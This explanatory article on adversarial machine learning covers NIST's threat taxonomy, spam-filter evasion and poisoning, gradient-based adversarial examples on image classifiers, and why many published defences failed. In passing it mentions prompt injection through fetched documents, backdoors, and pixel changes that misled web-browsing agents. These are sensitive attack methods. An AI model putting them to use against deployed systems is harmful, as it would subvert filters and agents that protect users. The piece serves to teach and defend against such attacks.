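# Security threats to machine learning models and the role of adversarial machine learning

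## What a learned model is and where it can be attacked

Machine learning produces programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The result, a learned model, is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values are set to fit a body of data. Email providers use learned models to filter spam, hospitals use them to read scans, and the language models behind chatbots are learned models too. Because their behaviour comes from data, these models give attackers openings that other software lacks. An attacker can tamper with the data before training, send the finished model inputs designed to cause errors, or work backwards from its answers to the training data or the model itself.

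Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them. The standard taxonomy of the field is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025. It limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems, and leaves other attacks on these systems, such as copying a model file with a stolen password, to ordinary cybersecurity. The field began with work on spam filters around 2004, and NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on it published between 2021 and July 2024.

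### A classifier with seven parameters

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through a model small enough to check by hand. Its task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The program first reduces the review to six numbers, its features: how many words appear on a list of positive words, how many on a list of negative ones, whether the word "no" occurs, how many first- and second-person pronouns there are, whether there is an exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the length. For the sample review these come to 3, 2, 1, 3, 0 and 4.19. Each feature has a weight, and there is one constant, the bias, of 0.1. Those seven numbers are the parameters. The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds everything up:

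$$z = 2.5(3) - 5.0(2) - 1.2(1) + 0.5(3) + 2.0(0) + 0.7(4.19) + 0.1 \approx 0.83$$

A squashing function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns this score into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. That is above 0.5, so the model classifies the review as positive.

The textbook supplies the weights, but in practice they come from training on reviews labeled with the right answers. Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. For this kind of classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss on the sample review is about 0.36 if the review is positive and about 1.2 if it is negative.

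The gradient is the list of numbers that measure how the loss changes as each parameter changes slightly. Here, the entry for each weight is the predicted probability minus the right answer (1 for positive, 0 for negative), multiplied by the corresponding feature. For a review that is truly positive, the difference is 0.70 − 1 = −0.30, so the entry for the first weight is −0.30 × 3 = −0.90. The minus sign means that raising this weight lowers the loss. The training program therefore raises it a little, adjusts the other parameters in the same way, and goes on to the next example. Lecture slides from Wellesley College compare this procedure, gradient descent, to reaching the bottom of a canyon by repeatedly looking for the steepest way down.

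After training, the developer measures accuracy on examples held back for the purpose, fixes the parameters, and puts the model to use on inputs it has not met before. (The literature calls this stage inference or deployment.)

An attacker can use the same calculus. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023) explains that training holds the inputs fixed and calculates how the loss changes with the parameters, while an attack holds the parameters fixed and calculates how the loss changes with the input. The attacker's calculation is almost trivial for the film-review classifier, because the score changes with each feature at a rate equal to its weight. The weight of −5.0 shows that adding a word from the negative list will lower the score most. One such word takes the probability from 0.70 to below 0.02, though a human reader would hardly change their mind about the review.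 Modern neural networks have far too many parameters for anyone to find the best change by looking at the weights, but Jurafsky and Martin describe such a network as a series of these small classifiers stacked on one another, and a computer can carry the gradient calculation through the whole stack.

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers. A language model that writes text also does classification, because it predicts the next word by treating every word in the vocabulary as a class. The program picks a word, appends it to the text so far and runs again. Much of what researchers learned by attacking classifiers therefore applies to language models. But a language model's output is open-ended, so it can include passages of the training data or material that the developer meant to keep users from obtaining. Vassilev and colleagues point out that language models also receive instructions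 and data through one channel, as a single stretch of text, which lets someone who controls the data slip instructions into it. The film-review classifier has no instructions to override. NIST's main division is between predictive AI (classifiers and models that estimate quantities) and generative AI.

### Why this is a different security problem

A programmer can usually fix a security hole in a conventional program by finding the faulty lines and rewriting them. A learned model may have no faulty lines to rewrite, because its code can be correct while the flaw lies in its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to inspect those parameters for planted weaknesses in the way they can often inspect open-source software.

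The parameters in turn depend on data that the developer rarely produced alone. For foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt to their own products, usually no single organisation controls all of the training data. Anyone who contributes to that data can slightly influence what the model does. Unlike ordinary software, which processes data without retaining its patterns, a learned model stores patterns from its training data in its parameters. The textbook chapter *Security & Privacy* identifies this as the reason sensitive information can later appear in a model's answers.

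Then there is an assumption built into the mathematics. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, set it out using the standard theory of learning. The theory supposes that examples come from some fixed but unknown probability distribution $D$. What the developer would like to minimise is the average loss over all of $D$:

$$r(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,l_h(x,y)\,]$$

Here $h$ is the model, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer and $l_h$ the loss. Since nobody knows $D$, the developer minimises the average loss over the training examples. Given enough examples, the theory guarantees that the result will probably be close to the best available, provided that the inputs the model receives in use also come from $D$. That is a fair assumption for an application like machine translation, but an adversary can deliberately make it false by changing the training data or the inputs.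 Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to such a mismatch between the training data and the inputs in use.

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives an example of a problem that doesn't require an attacker. An insurer's model classifies applicants as having a high risk of cancer, a high risk of diabetes, or a low risk. If it receives the records of someone who is only short-sighted, it still returns one of these three classes, because nothing in the system checks whether the model should classify that input.

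Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to an average. A model could in principle score 100% on its test data and still be wrong on a great many inputs that almost never occur by chance, and an attacker need not rely on chance to find them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it quickly.

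Hostile inputs are an old problem in other software too. Vassilev and colleagues compare the mixing of instructions and data in language models to SQL injection, a decades-old way of inserting malicious commands into a database query. A learned model also inherits every weakness of the computer that runs it. But machine learning seems to lack the kind of assurance that cryptographers can often give. Widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proof of security, so developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can show that they don't.

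### Threat models

Researchers can test the claim that a model is secure only if it comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, they can test whether a model keeps its accuracy when an attacker who has seen all its parameters changes at most one word of a review. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence itself, since without one no experiment could show that the defence had failed.

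NIST sorts attackers' goals into three categories taken from general computer security. An integrity violation makes the model give wrong answers that suit the attacker. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting useful service, for instance because bad training data has ruined the model's accuracy or because certain inputs make it run very slowly. A privacy compromise discloses something restricted, and NIST uses the term broadly to include theft of the model as well as exposure of personal data. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which a user gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's output.

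An attack takes place either during training or during use. The table shows the stage and goal of the main attacks discussed below. NIST calls model stealing "model extraction", and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses the term "model inversion" in an older classification.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input so that a trained model answers wrongly | Use | The input | Wrong answers |
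| Poisoning: changing the training data | Training | Some examples, sometimes their labels | Wrong answers or breakdown |
| Backdoor: planting behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | Training, then use | Some examples, and a later input | Wrong answers; in generative models also disclosure or misuse |
| Prompt injection: placing instructions in text that a language model takes in | Use | A prompt, document or web page | Any of the four |
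| Model stealing: reproducing a model from its answers | Use | Queries | Disclosure of the model |
| Membership inference: deciding whether a record was in the training data | Use | Queries | Disclosure of data |
| Model inversion: inferring hidden attributes or typical inputs | Use | Queries | Disclosure of data |
| Training-data extraction: getting a model to output its training data | Use | Queries | Disclosure of data |

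Although the attacks are listed in separate rows, one can lead to another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies them by the direction of influence between data and models, partly to show these links. Poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and a thief can practise other attacks on a stolen copy. This scheme gives little space to evasion, which is one reason to keep NIST's as the frame.

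Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's parameters and usually everything else about it. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows a network's design but not its parameters. A white-box attacker of the film-review classifier can read the −5.0 weight directly. A black-box attacker could learn much the same thing by submitting the review twice, once with an extra negative word, and comparing the two probabilities.

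Black-box attacks are more practical because they need only the access that any customer has. Researchers still test defences against white-box attackers, partly out of caution and partly because an insider may leak the parameters or somebody may recover them from a device that contains the model. Papernot adds that an attacker can train a substitute on the hidden model's answers, and that inputs which fool the substitute often fool the original. Even a black-box attacker always knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware author who adds harmless code that never runs. This has no effect on a detector that monitors what programs do when they run, so the malware author has to know at least what kind of evidence the detector uses.

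### Who the attackers are

The most obvious attacker is a user, who can query the model and may have an account. Examples include a spammer who tests messages against a filter and a competitor who wants to copy a model without paying to develop it.

A supplier of data could attack a model without ever touching the finished system. Developers collect training text and images from a vast number of websites, any of which could carry material intended to manipulate the model. Generative AI gives suppliers another opportunity after training, because many applications fetch documents or web pages while they run and pass them to the model. NIST calls the ability to alter this fetched material resource control. Companies that offer pretrained models for others to build on also belong in this group, since they could plant a backdoor before handing the model over.

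A less obvious attacker is the developer or server operator who runs the training but has no right to see the data. NIST's scheme largely leaves this attacker out, because its treatment of privacy covers only disclosures after deployment. The case comes up in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals or phone owners keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) considers many possible attackers in this setting, including participants who inspect each version of the model they receive and analysts who compare versions from several training runs. It also surveys ways to limit what the server can learn. Such an attacker need not break any rule of the procedure. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro call an attack passive when the attacker changes nothing and only draws inferences from the updates. The small classifier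 helps explain why this could work, since its gradient for one review is that review's list of features multiplied by a single number.

People who call adversarial machine learning the first line of defence for data-driven systems may mean that developers should attack their own model before anyone else does, a rule Biggio and Roli call "be proactive". Or they may mean that it protects the model, above all through adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked inputs to the training data so that the model learns to answer them correctly.

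## Spam filters: an early case of evasion and poisoning

Spammers write the messages that a spam filter classifies, and they lose money whenever it classifies them correctly. This gave them a reason to attack learned models well before most other people had one.

### How a word-based filter scores a message

In 2002 Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, reported that a filter could miss fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 just by combining the spam probabilities of individual words. The usual way of doing this is called naive Bayes. The program takes a collection of spam and a collection of legitimate mail, and counts how many messages in each contain a given word. It then scores a new message by adding up logarithms:

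$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

The first term depends on how much of all mail is spam. Each word then adds a weight. A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds about 2.3, and a word equally common in both adds nothing. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The film-review classifier also uses a weighted sum, but its weights come from gradient descent, while the filter's come from counting. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent, so a word more common in legitimate mail lowers the total by the same amount whatever the other words are.

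Suppose a filter blocks only messages that score above 0, and a spam message scores +3, which means odds of about 20 to 1 that it is spam. The spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds six words at the bottom, each worth −0.5 because it is about 1.6 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The score falls to 3 − 6(0.5) = 0, so the filter delivers the message. A seventh word would leave the spammer some margin. This is the simplest form of evasion, in which the attacker changes the message but not the filter.

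Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, pointed out that spammers could get past such a filter only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones. They avoided bad words by writing "vi@gra", for example. Finding out which words a filter counted as good was harder.

### Finding the innocent words

Paul Graham thought that spammers had no way of knowing which words are most innocent in someone's mail, because these are the names of friends and the vocabulary of the person's job, which differ from one person to the next. John Graham-Cumming tested this on his own filter, POPFile, for a talk at a 2004 spam conference at MIT, and describes the test in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). When he added random words to spam, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then sent a single user 10,000 messages with random words, each containing a remote image that reported back if the message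 arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. This identified a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter.

An email program that doesn't load remote images defeats this attack, but a spammer may not need the feedback. In the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported looking up the uncommon words that appeared near his email address online. His filter treated around 40% of them as purely innocent, although this method worked less well than the one with feedback.

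*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. The spammer gains something if a message gets through, loses something for every word changed, and gives up when the loss exceeds the gain. One experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and let the spammer add up to 20 words to each spam message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the attack. When a message looks innocent, this filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into it, and adds their probability to the probability that the message is spam. It missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

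That recovery depends on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the filter's weights, and the spammer does not expect the filter to adapt. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding, the game never stabilized. Words that the spammer used heavily stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them, and they became signs of legitimate mail again.

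In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much a spammer could learn only by sending test messages to an account behind the filter. Their method starts with one legitimate message and one spam message and changes words one at a time until the filter's classification flips. This produces two messages that differ by one word and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Even a word with a small weight can change the classification of a message this close to the threshold, so further test messages show which words are innocent.

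They proved that, if every changed word counts equally, a spammer can find a disguise with at most twice as many changes as the best one, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also proved that it can be computationally intractable to work out whether a given word ever affects the filter's decision. An attacker can therefore beat a filter without learning all of its rule. On filters trained with 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, the typical disguise for naive Bayes took 23 changed words and about 261,000 queries. An attacker who tried only 1,000 common words needed 34 changes but only about 25,000 queries. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes, the search could not start because it never found the initial pair.

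Most spammers would rather have one list of words that works for many messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, the latter being the same kind of model as the film-review classifier.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
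|---|---|---|
| Words common in public text but rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Any innocent words found by querying | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The most innocent words found by querying | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two in ordinary use, missing 31% fewer spam messages, but an attacker who could query it needed far fewer words to get past it, because it gave some words very large weights and the attacker could search for those. Whether tens of thousands of queries are too many depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

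The only effective remedy they knew was frequent retraining. Their attacks had cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. After retraining on a batch of mail that included the disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. This remedy depends on the filter's owner retraining faster than spammers can find new words, and the filter keeps learning from messages that spammers wrote.

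### Poisoning the SpamBayes filter

In 2006 it was still reasonable to think poisoning was a minor danger. Graham-Cumming had tried flooding a self-training filter with spam messages of one random word each, to dilute the evidence against real spam words. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. After reviewing the published attacks, he concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

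Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described an attack that took much less effort in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The target was SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attack was meant to make the filter block legitimate mail, so that the victim would either switch it off and see all the spam or miss a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Graham-Cumming's review mentions an earlier attempt, from 2004, to cause false alarms using common English words.

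The attacker sends emails stuffed with ordinary words. The victim or the filter labels them as spam, which is correct, and the filter later retrains on them. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of these emails but not choose the headers, and could never get one labelled as legitimate. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score between 0 (innocent) and 1 (spam):

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

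Here $s$ is the fraction of the spam in the training data that contains the word, and $h$ is the same fraction for legitimate mail. For example, with 5,000 messages of each kind, an uncommon word that occurs in 10 legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises its score to about 0.91. If the attack emails also contain a common word that occurs in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, its score rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, which slightly softens the effect. The attack therefore does most damage to the uncommon words that had been the best evidence that a message was legitimate.

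Nelson and colleagues drew training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. They tested the filter on messages held back from training. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. A stronger one used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on at that point.

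The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the training text because each attack email was very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. At 1%, the ratio would be about 3 to 1. Limiting the length of training messages might therefore make this version of the attack harder, though Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to size checks.

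A second version, the focused attack, needs less text because it targets a single email that the attacker expects the victim to receive. The attacker guesses some of the email's words, such as the names of a rival company and its products, and puts them in spam. With 300 attack emails added to 5,000 ordinary ones, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages. That percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets.

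Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact, which tests each message before the filter learns from it. It trains one small filter on 20 trusted messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares their errors on 50 further messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if it increases errors too much. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those values rejected all the attack emails and none of the 120 ordinary ones.

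This test was small and preliminary, and the defence failed against the focused attack. That attack targets a message that has not arrived yet, so its effect may not show up on mail the defender already has. Another defence, which adjusted the filter's thresholds after each round of training, stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam. But it left almost all real spam in the "unsure" category, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

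### From spam to a general classification

The same Berkeley group had predicted this kind of attack before carrying it out. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) drew on the spam studies of 2004 and 2005, though its main example was network intrusion detection. It classified attacks on learning systems in general by three properties. The first is whether the attack influences the training data (causative) or only probes or exploits the finished model (exploratory). The second is whether it concerns particular inputs (targeted) or accepts any error of the right kind (indiscriminate). The third is whether it violates integrity or availability, a distinction that NIST's taxonomy still uses.

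Adding innocent words to spam is an exploratory integrity attack, as were most of the attacks on spam filters up to then. The scheme also included causative availability attacks, and Barreno and colleagues asked whether someone could confuse a filter into rejecting valid email. The two attacks on SpamBayes, one indiscriminate and the other targeted, showed that this was possible. The classification was therefore useful for finding new attacks as well as categorizing known ones. It had no separate category for privacy, although Barreno and colleagues warned that a model's decision rule might reveal confidential facts about its training data.

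They also hoped to calculate the minimum effort an attack requires. They cite an older result by Kearns and Li, which shows that if an attacker controls at least $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training examples, no learner can in general guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$. For an error rate of 10%, that is about 9% of the data. This limit applies to every learner, but a particular algorithm can do far worse, as SpamBayes did when the attacker controlled only 1%.

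Barreno and colleagues analysed a very simple detector, which accepts anything within a fixed radius of the average of its training data and retrains on whatever it accepts. An attacker can move the average towards a forbidden point by repeatedly submitting data at the edge of that radius. If the detector starts with $N$ ordinary examples, moving it by $D$ radii takes at least $N(e^{D}-1)$ attack points, or about 1.7 times the original data for one radius and 6.4 times for two. Real filters had no such guarantee. Barreno and colleagues also listed defences, such as penalising complicated models or adding randomness, which they themselves described as speculative.

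### Simulating the attacker first

Biggio and Roli count the altered spam of 2004 and 2005 as adversarial examples. They use this history to correct the common belief that adversarial machine learning began in 2014, when work on image-recognition networks made such examples famous. They also describe how filter developers responded to each new kind of spam only after it had reached people's inboxes. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, where word-based filters couldn't read it. Developers responded with text recognition and with signatures of known images. Spammers then added visual noise similar to that in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and developers trained models on the visual features of the images.

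Biggio and Roli argue that designers should go through this cycle themselves before releasing a system. The designer works out what an attacker might want and be able to do, simulates the attack, changes the system if the damage warrants it, and repeats the process. They recommend plotting accuracy against increasingly strong attacks, because the model that does best on ordinary data may not hold up best under attack. For example, when Lowd and Meek retrained their maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights, an attacker needed 60% to 100% more words to get past it.

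The result of a simulation also depends on how good the simulated attack is. In 2013, as Biggio and Roli recount, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attempt succeeded with only 0.025% of the files. They suspected that the detector was robust because its rule was nonlinear (it did not simply add up weights). Biggio, Roli and others then used the gradient of a model's score with respect to its input to find the most damaging changes, which worked against nonlinear models too. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that PDF detectors of this kind were vulnerable. Their original attack had suited models that add up weights, so its failure was poor evidence that the detector was secure.

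## Image classifiers: small changes that cause wrong answers

The gradient attack that defeated the PDF detectors works on any model whose score changes smoothly with its input. Attackers have more freedom with images than with PDFs or spam. An attacker can add content to a PDF but can't safely remove any, and a spammer has to keep the sales pitch. A small colour image is a list of about 3,000 numbers, and an attacker can change every one of them slightly while the picture still looks the same.

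### Two discoveries in 2013

The PDF attack comes from Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which appeared in 2013 and went online in 2017. They considered a detector that gives each input $x$ a score $g(x)$, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input $x_0$ and looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\, g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}$$

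where $d$ measures how far the altered input is from the original. To find it, the attacker calculates how the score changes with each input value, takes a small step that lowers the score, moves the result back within the limit if it has gone too far, and repeats until the score stops falling. Stopping as soon as the score drops below zero would be a mistake, because the defender could catch such an input by adjusting the threshold slightly.

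This search can reach inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the score means very little. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term that favours inputs resembling known legitimate examples, although this required more changes. They first tested the method on handwritten digits. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* recounts that a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, labelled an image as a 7 when any person would read it as a 3.

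In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same phenomenon while studying what image networks learn. They expected that a tiny change to a picture would not change its label. To test this, they took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that made the network classify $x+r$ as $l$. That problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised $c|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l)$ instead and searched for the value of $c$ that gave the smallest successful change.

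Szegedy and colleagues found a small change that caused a wrong answer for every image they tried, on every network. They altered a series of randomly chosen pictures so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified them all as "ostrich". The average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. They named these altered images adversarial examples.

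Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes, even when the noise is much larger. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

### How many invisible changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a much faster recipe, now known as the fast gradient sign method:

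$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, l_h(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x\, l_h$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker needs one gradient calculation and no search.

A linear model makes it easy to see why this works. Take an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 values in all, and a classifier that adds up weighted values as the film-review classifier does. Let $\varepsilon$ be 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and let the weights have an average size of 0.02. If the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, the score falls by

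$$3072 \times 0.02 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.9$$

No single change is visible, but together they lower the score from 1.0 (a probability of 73%) to about −0.9 (29%). If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only 0.035 if all the weights had that same size. The attack therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise of the same size, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

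In the best-known example from this work, a network was 57.7% confident that a photograph showed a panda. After each pixel value changed by roughly one brightness level, the network was 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon.

### Why attacks transfer

An attacker who cannot see a model can train a substitute, design an attack against it, and use that attack on the original, as Papernot pointed out. Biggio and colleagues had already included this technique in their method, and Biggio and Roli note that it also works against decision trees, which have no useful gradient. It is odd that an attack designed for one network works on another, since networks trained separately end up with different parameters.

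Szegedy and colleagues tested whether images of digits altered to fool one model also fool another. When they altered images to fool one small network, a second, smaller network misclassified 20% of them, while larger random noise caused no errors in the second network. Fooling a heavily constrained linear model took larger changes, and the resulting images fooled the two networks nearly half the time. Altered images also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

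Goodfellow and colleagues explain this through linearity. If networks behave roughly like weighted sums, and models trained for the same task arrive at similar weights, then a change that lines up with one model's weights will largely line up with another's. In the example above, suppose that a second model's weights have the same sign as the first's for only three quarters of the pixel values. The attack still shifts the second model's score by about half as much, close to 1.0, which is far more than random noise would.

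### Stickers on a stop sign

These attacks assume that the attacker can edit the image file. A camera captures an object from changing distances and angles, which could easily obscure a change of one or two brightness levels. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues therefore optimised a pattern over many views of a stop sign and confined it to a few black and white stickers. Their classifier misclassified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

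The target was a small classifier that the researchers had trained themselves on a public collection of American road signs, and they knew its parameters. IBM's *什么是对抗性机器学习？* ("What is adversarial machine learning?") incorrectly describes it as a model used by self-driving cars. The experiment shows that the attack works on camera images, but it provides little evidence about whether a real car would drive through the junction, because a car also has maps and other sensors. The stickers were also plainly visible, though a passer-by might take them for graffiti.

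Newer systems share this weakness. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* adapts the same gradient methods to a model that answers questions about pictures. In its example, the model is given a picture of a red traffic light and asked "should I stop or go?" *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment by Wu and colleagues on web-browsing agents that work from screenshots. Imperceptible changes to fewer than 5% of a page's pixels misled the agents 67% of the time, and in some set-ups letting an agent reflect for longer made the attack more successful.

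### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues added attacked images of handwritten digits to a network's training data, and its error rate on images from their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a model trained only on attacks that use a single large step may still fail against attacks that use many small steps.

Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), stated what the defender should be aiming for:

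$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} l_h(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The notation $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss the most. The developer chooses a model that keeps this worst-case loss low, which is the outer minimum. Ordinary training leaves out the maximum and minimizes the loss on unaltered images.

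The inner problem cannot be solved exactly for a neural network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This method repeats the fast gradient step with a smaller step size, and after each step it limits every pixel's total change from the original to at most $\varepsilon$. With seven steps for each batch of images, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

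They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. They measured the model's accuracy on attacked images at 45.8%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that retests published defences with a fixed set of four strong attacks called AutoAttack, lists it at 44.04%. A drop of less than two points after years of better attacks is very good by the field's standards.

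### The defences that failed

Most other defences did much worse. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers mostly reported these failures in batches, because they no longer consider breaking a single defence worth publishing. Nearly every defence had stopped the attacks its inventors tried, but failed against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

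In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors, which try to spot and reject altered images instead of classifying them correctly. The detectors' inventors had mostly tested them against attacks that ignored the detector, and often only on handwritten digits, where altering an image leaves some statistical differences that don't appear in photographs. Carlini and Wagner added the detector's score to the attack's loss, so that one search fooled both the classifier and the detector.

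A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Consider a defence that rounds each pixel value to a coarse scale before classifying. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient never moves. The model looks perfectly robust, but the harmful images are still there, and the attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding did not happen. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. With methods like these the researchers broke six of the defences completely and one in part. (Carlini, Rando and colleagues put the total at eight.)

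By 2020, inventors knew they had to test their defences against adaptive attacks, and many did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, although the inventors had attempted such tests. The inventors' attacks had been too weak. Some combined so many terms in one loss function that the search got stuck, and others reused a technique that had broken an earlier defence without checking that it suited the new one. In 2022, Croce and colleagues did the same to nine defences that adjust themselves to each incoming image.

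A bug in the evaluation code can make a defence look stronger than it is, just as a weak attack can. Sabre, a defence, was published at a leading security conference in 2024, and Carlini showed the same year that correcting one line of its evaluation code reduced its accuracy under attack to 0%. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends checks that would catch many such cases. For example, an attacker who can change an image without limit must be able to reduce the model's accuracy to 0%, and an attack without access to the gradient should not beat one that has it. Some of these checks are now automated, and *Auto-ART* (2026) reports one that flagged 11 of 12 known cases of useless gradients.

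Several defences on the RobustBench leaderboard have been broken. Two from 2019 and 2020, both published at major conferences, keep less than 0.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, because it runs the same attacks on every defence. One model keeps 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% on images made to fool the simpler network it is based on. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) find that defences for language models also look stronger under fixed attacks than under attacks adapted to them.

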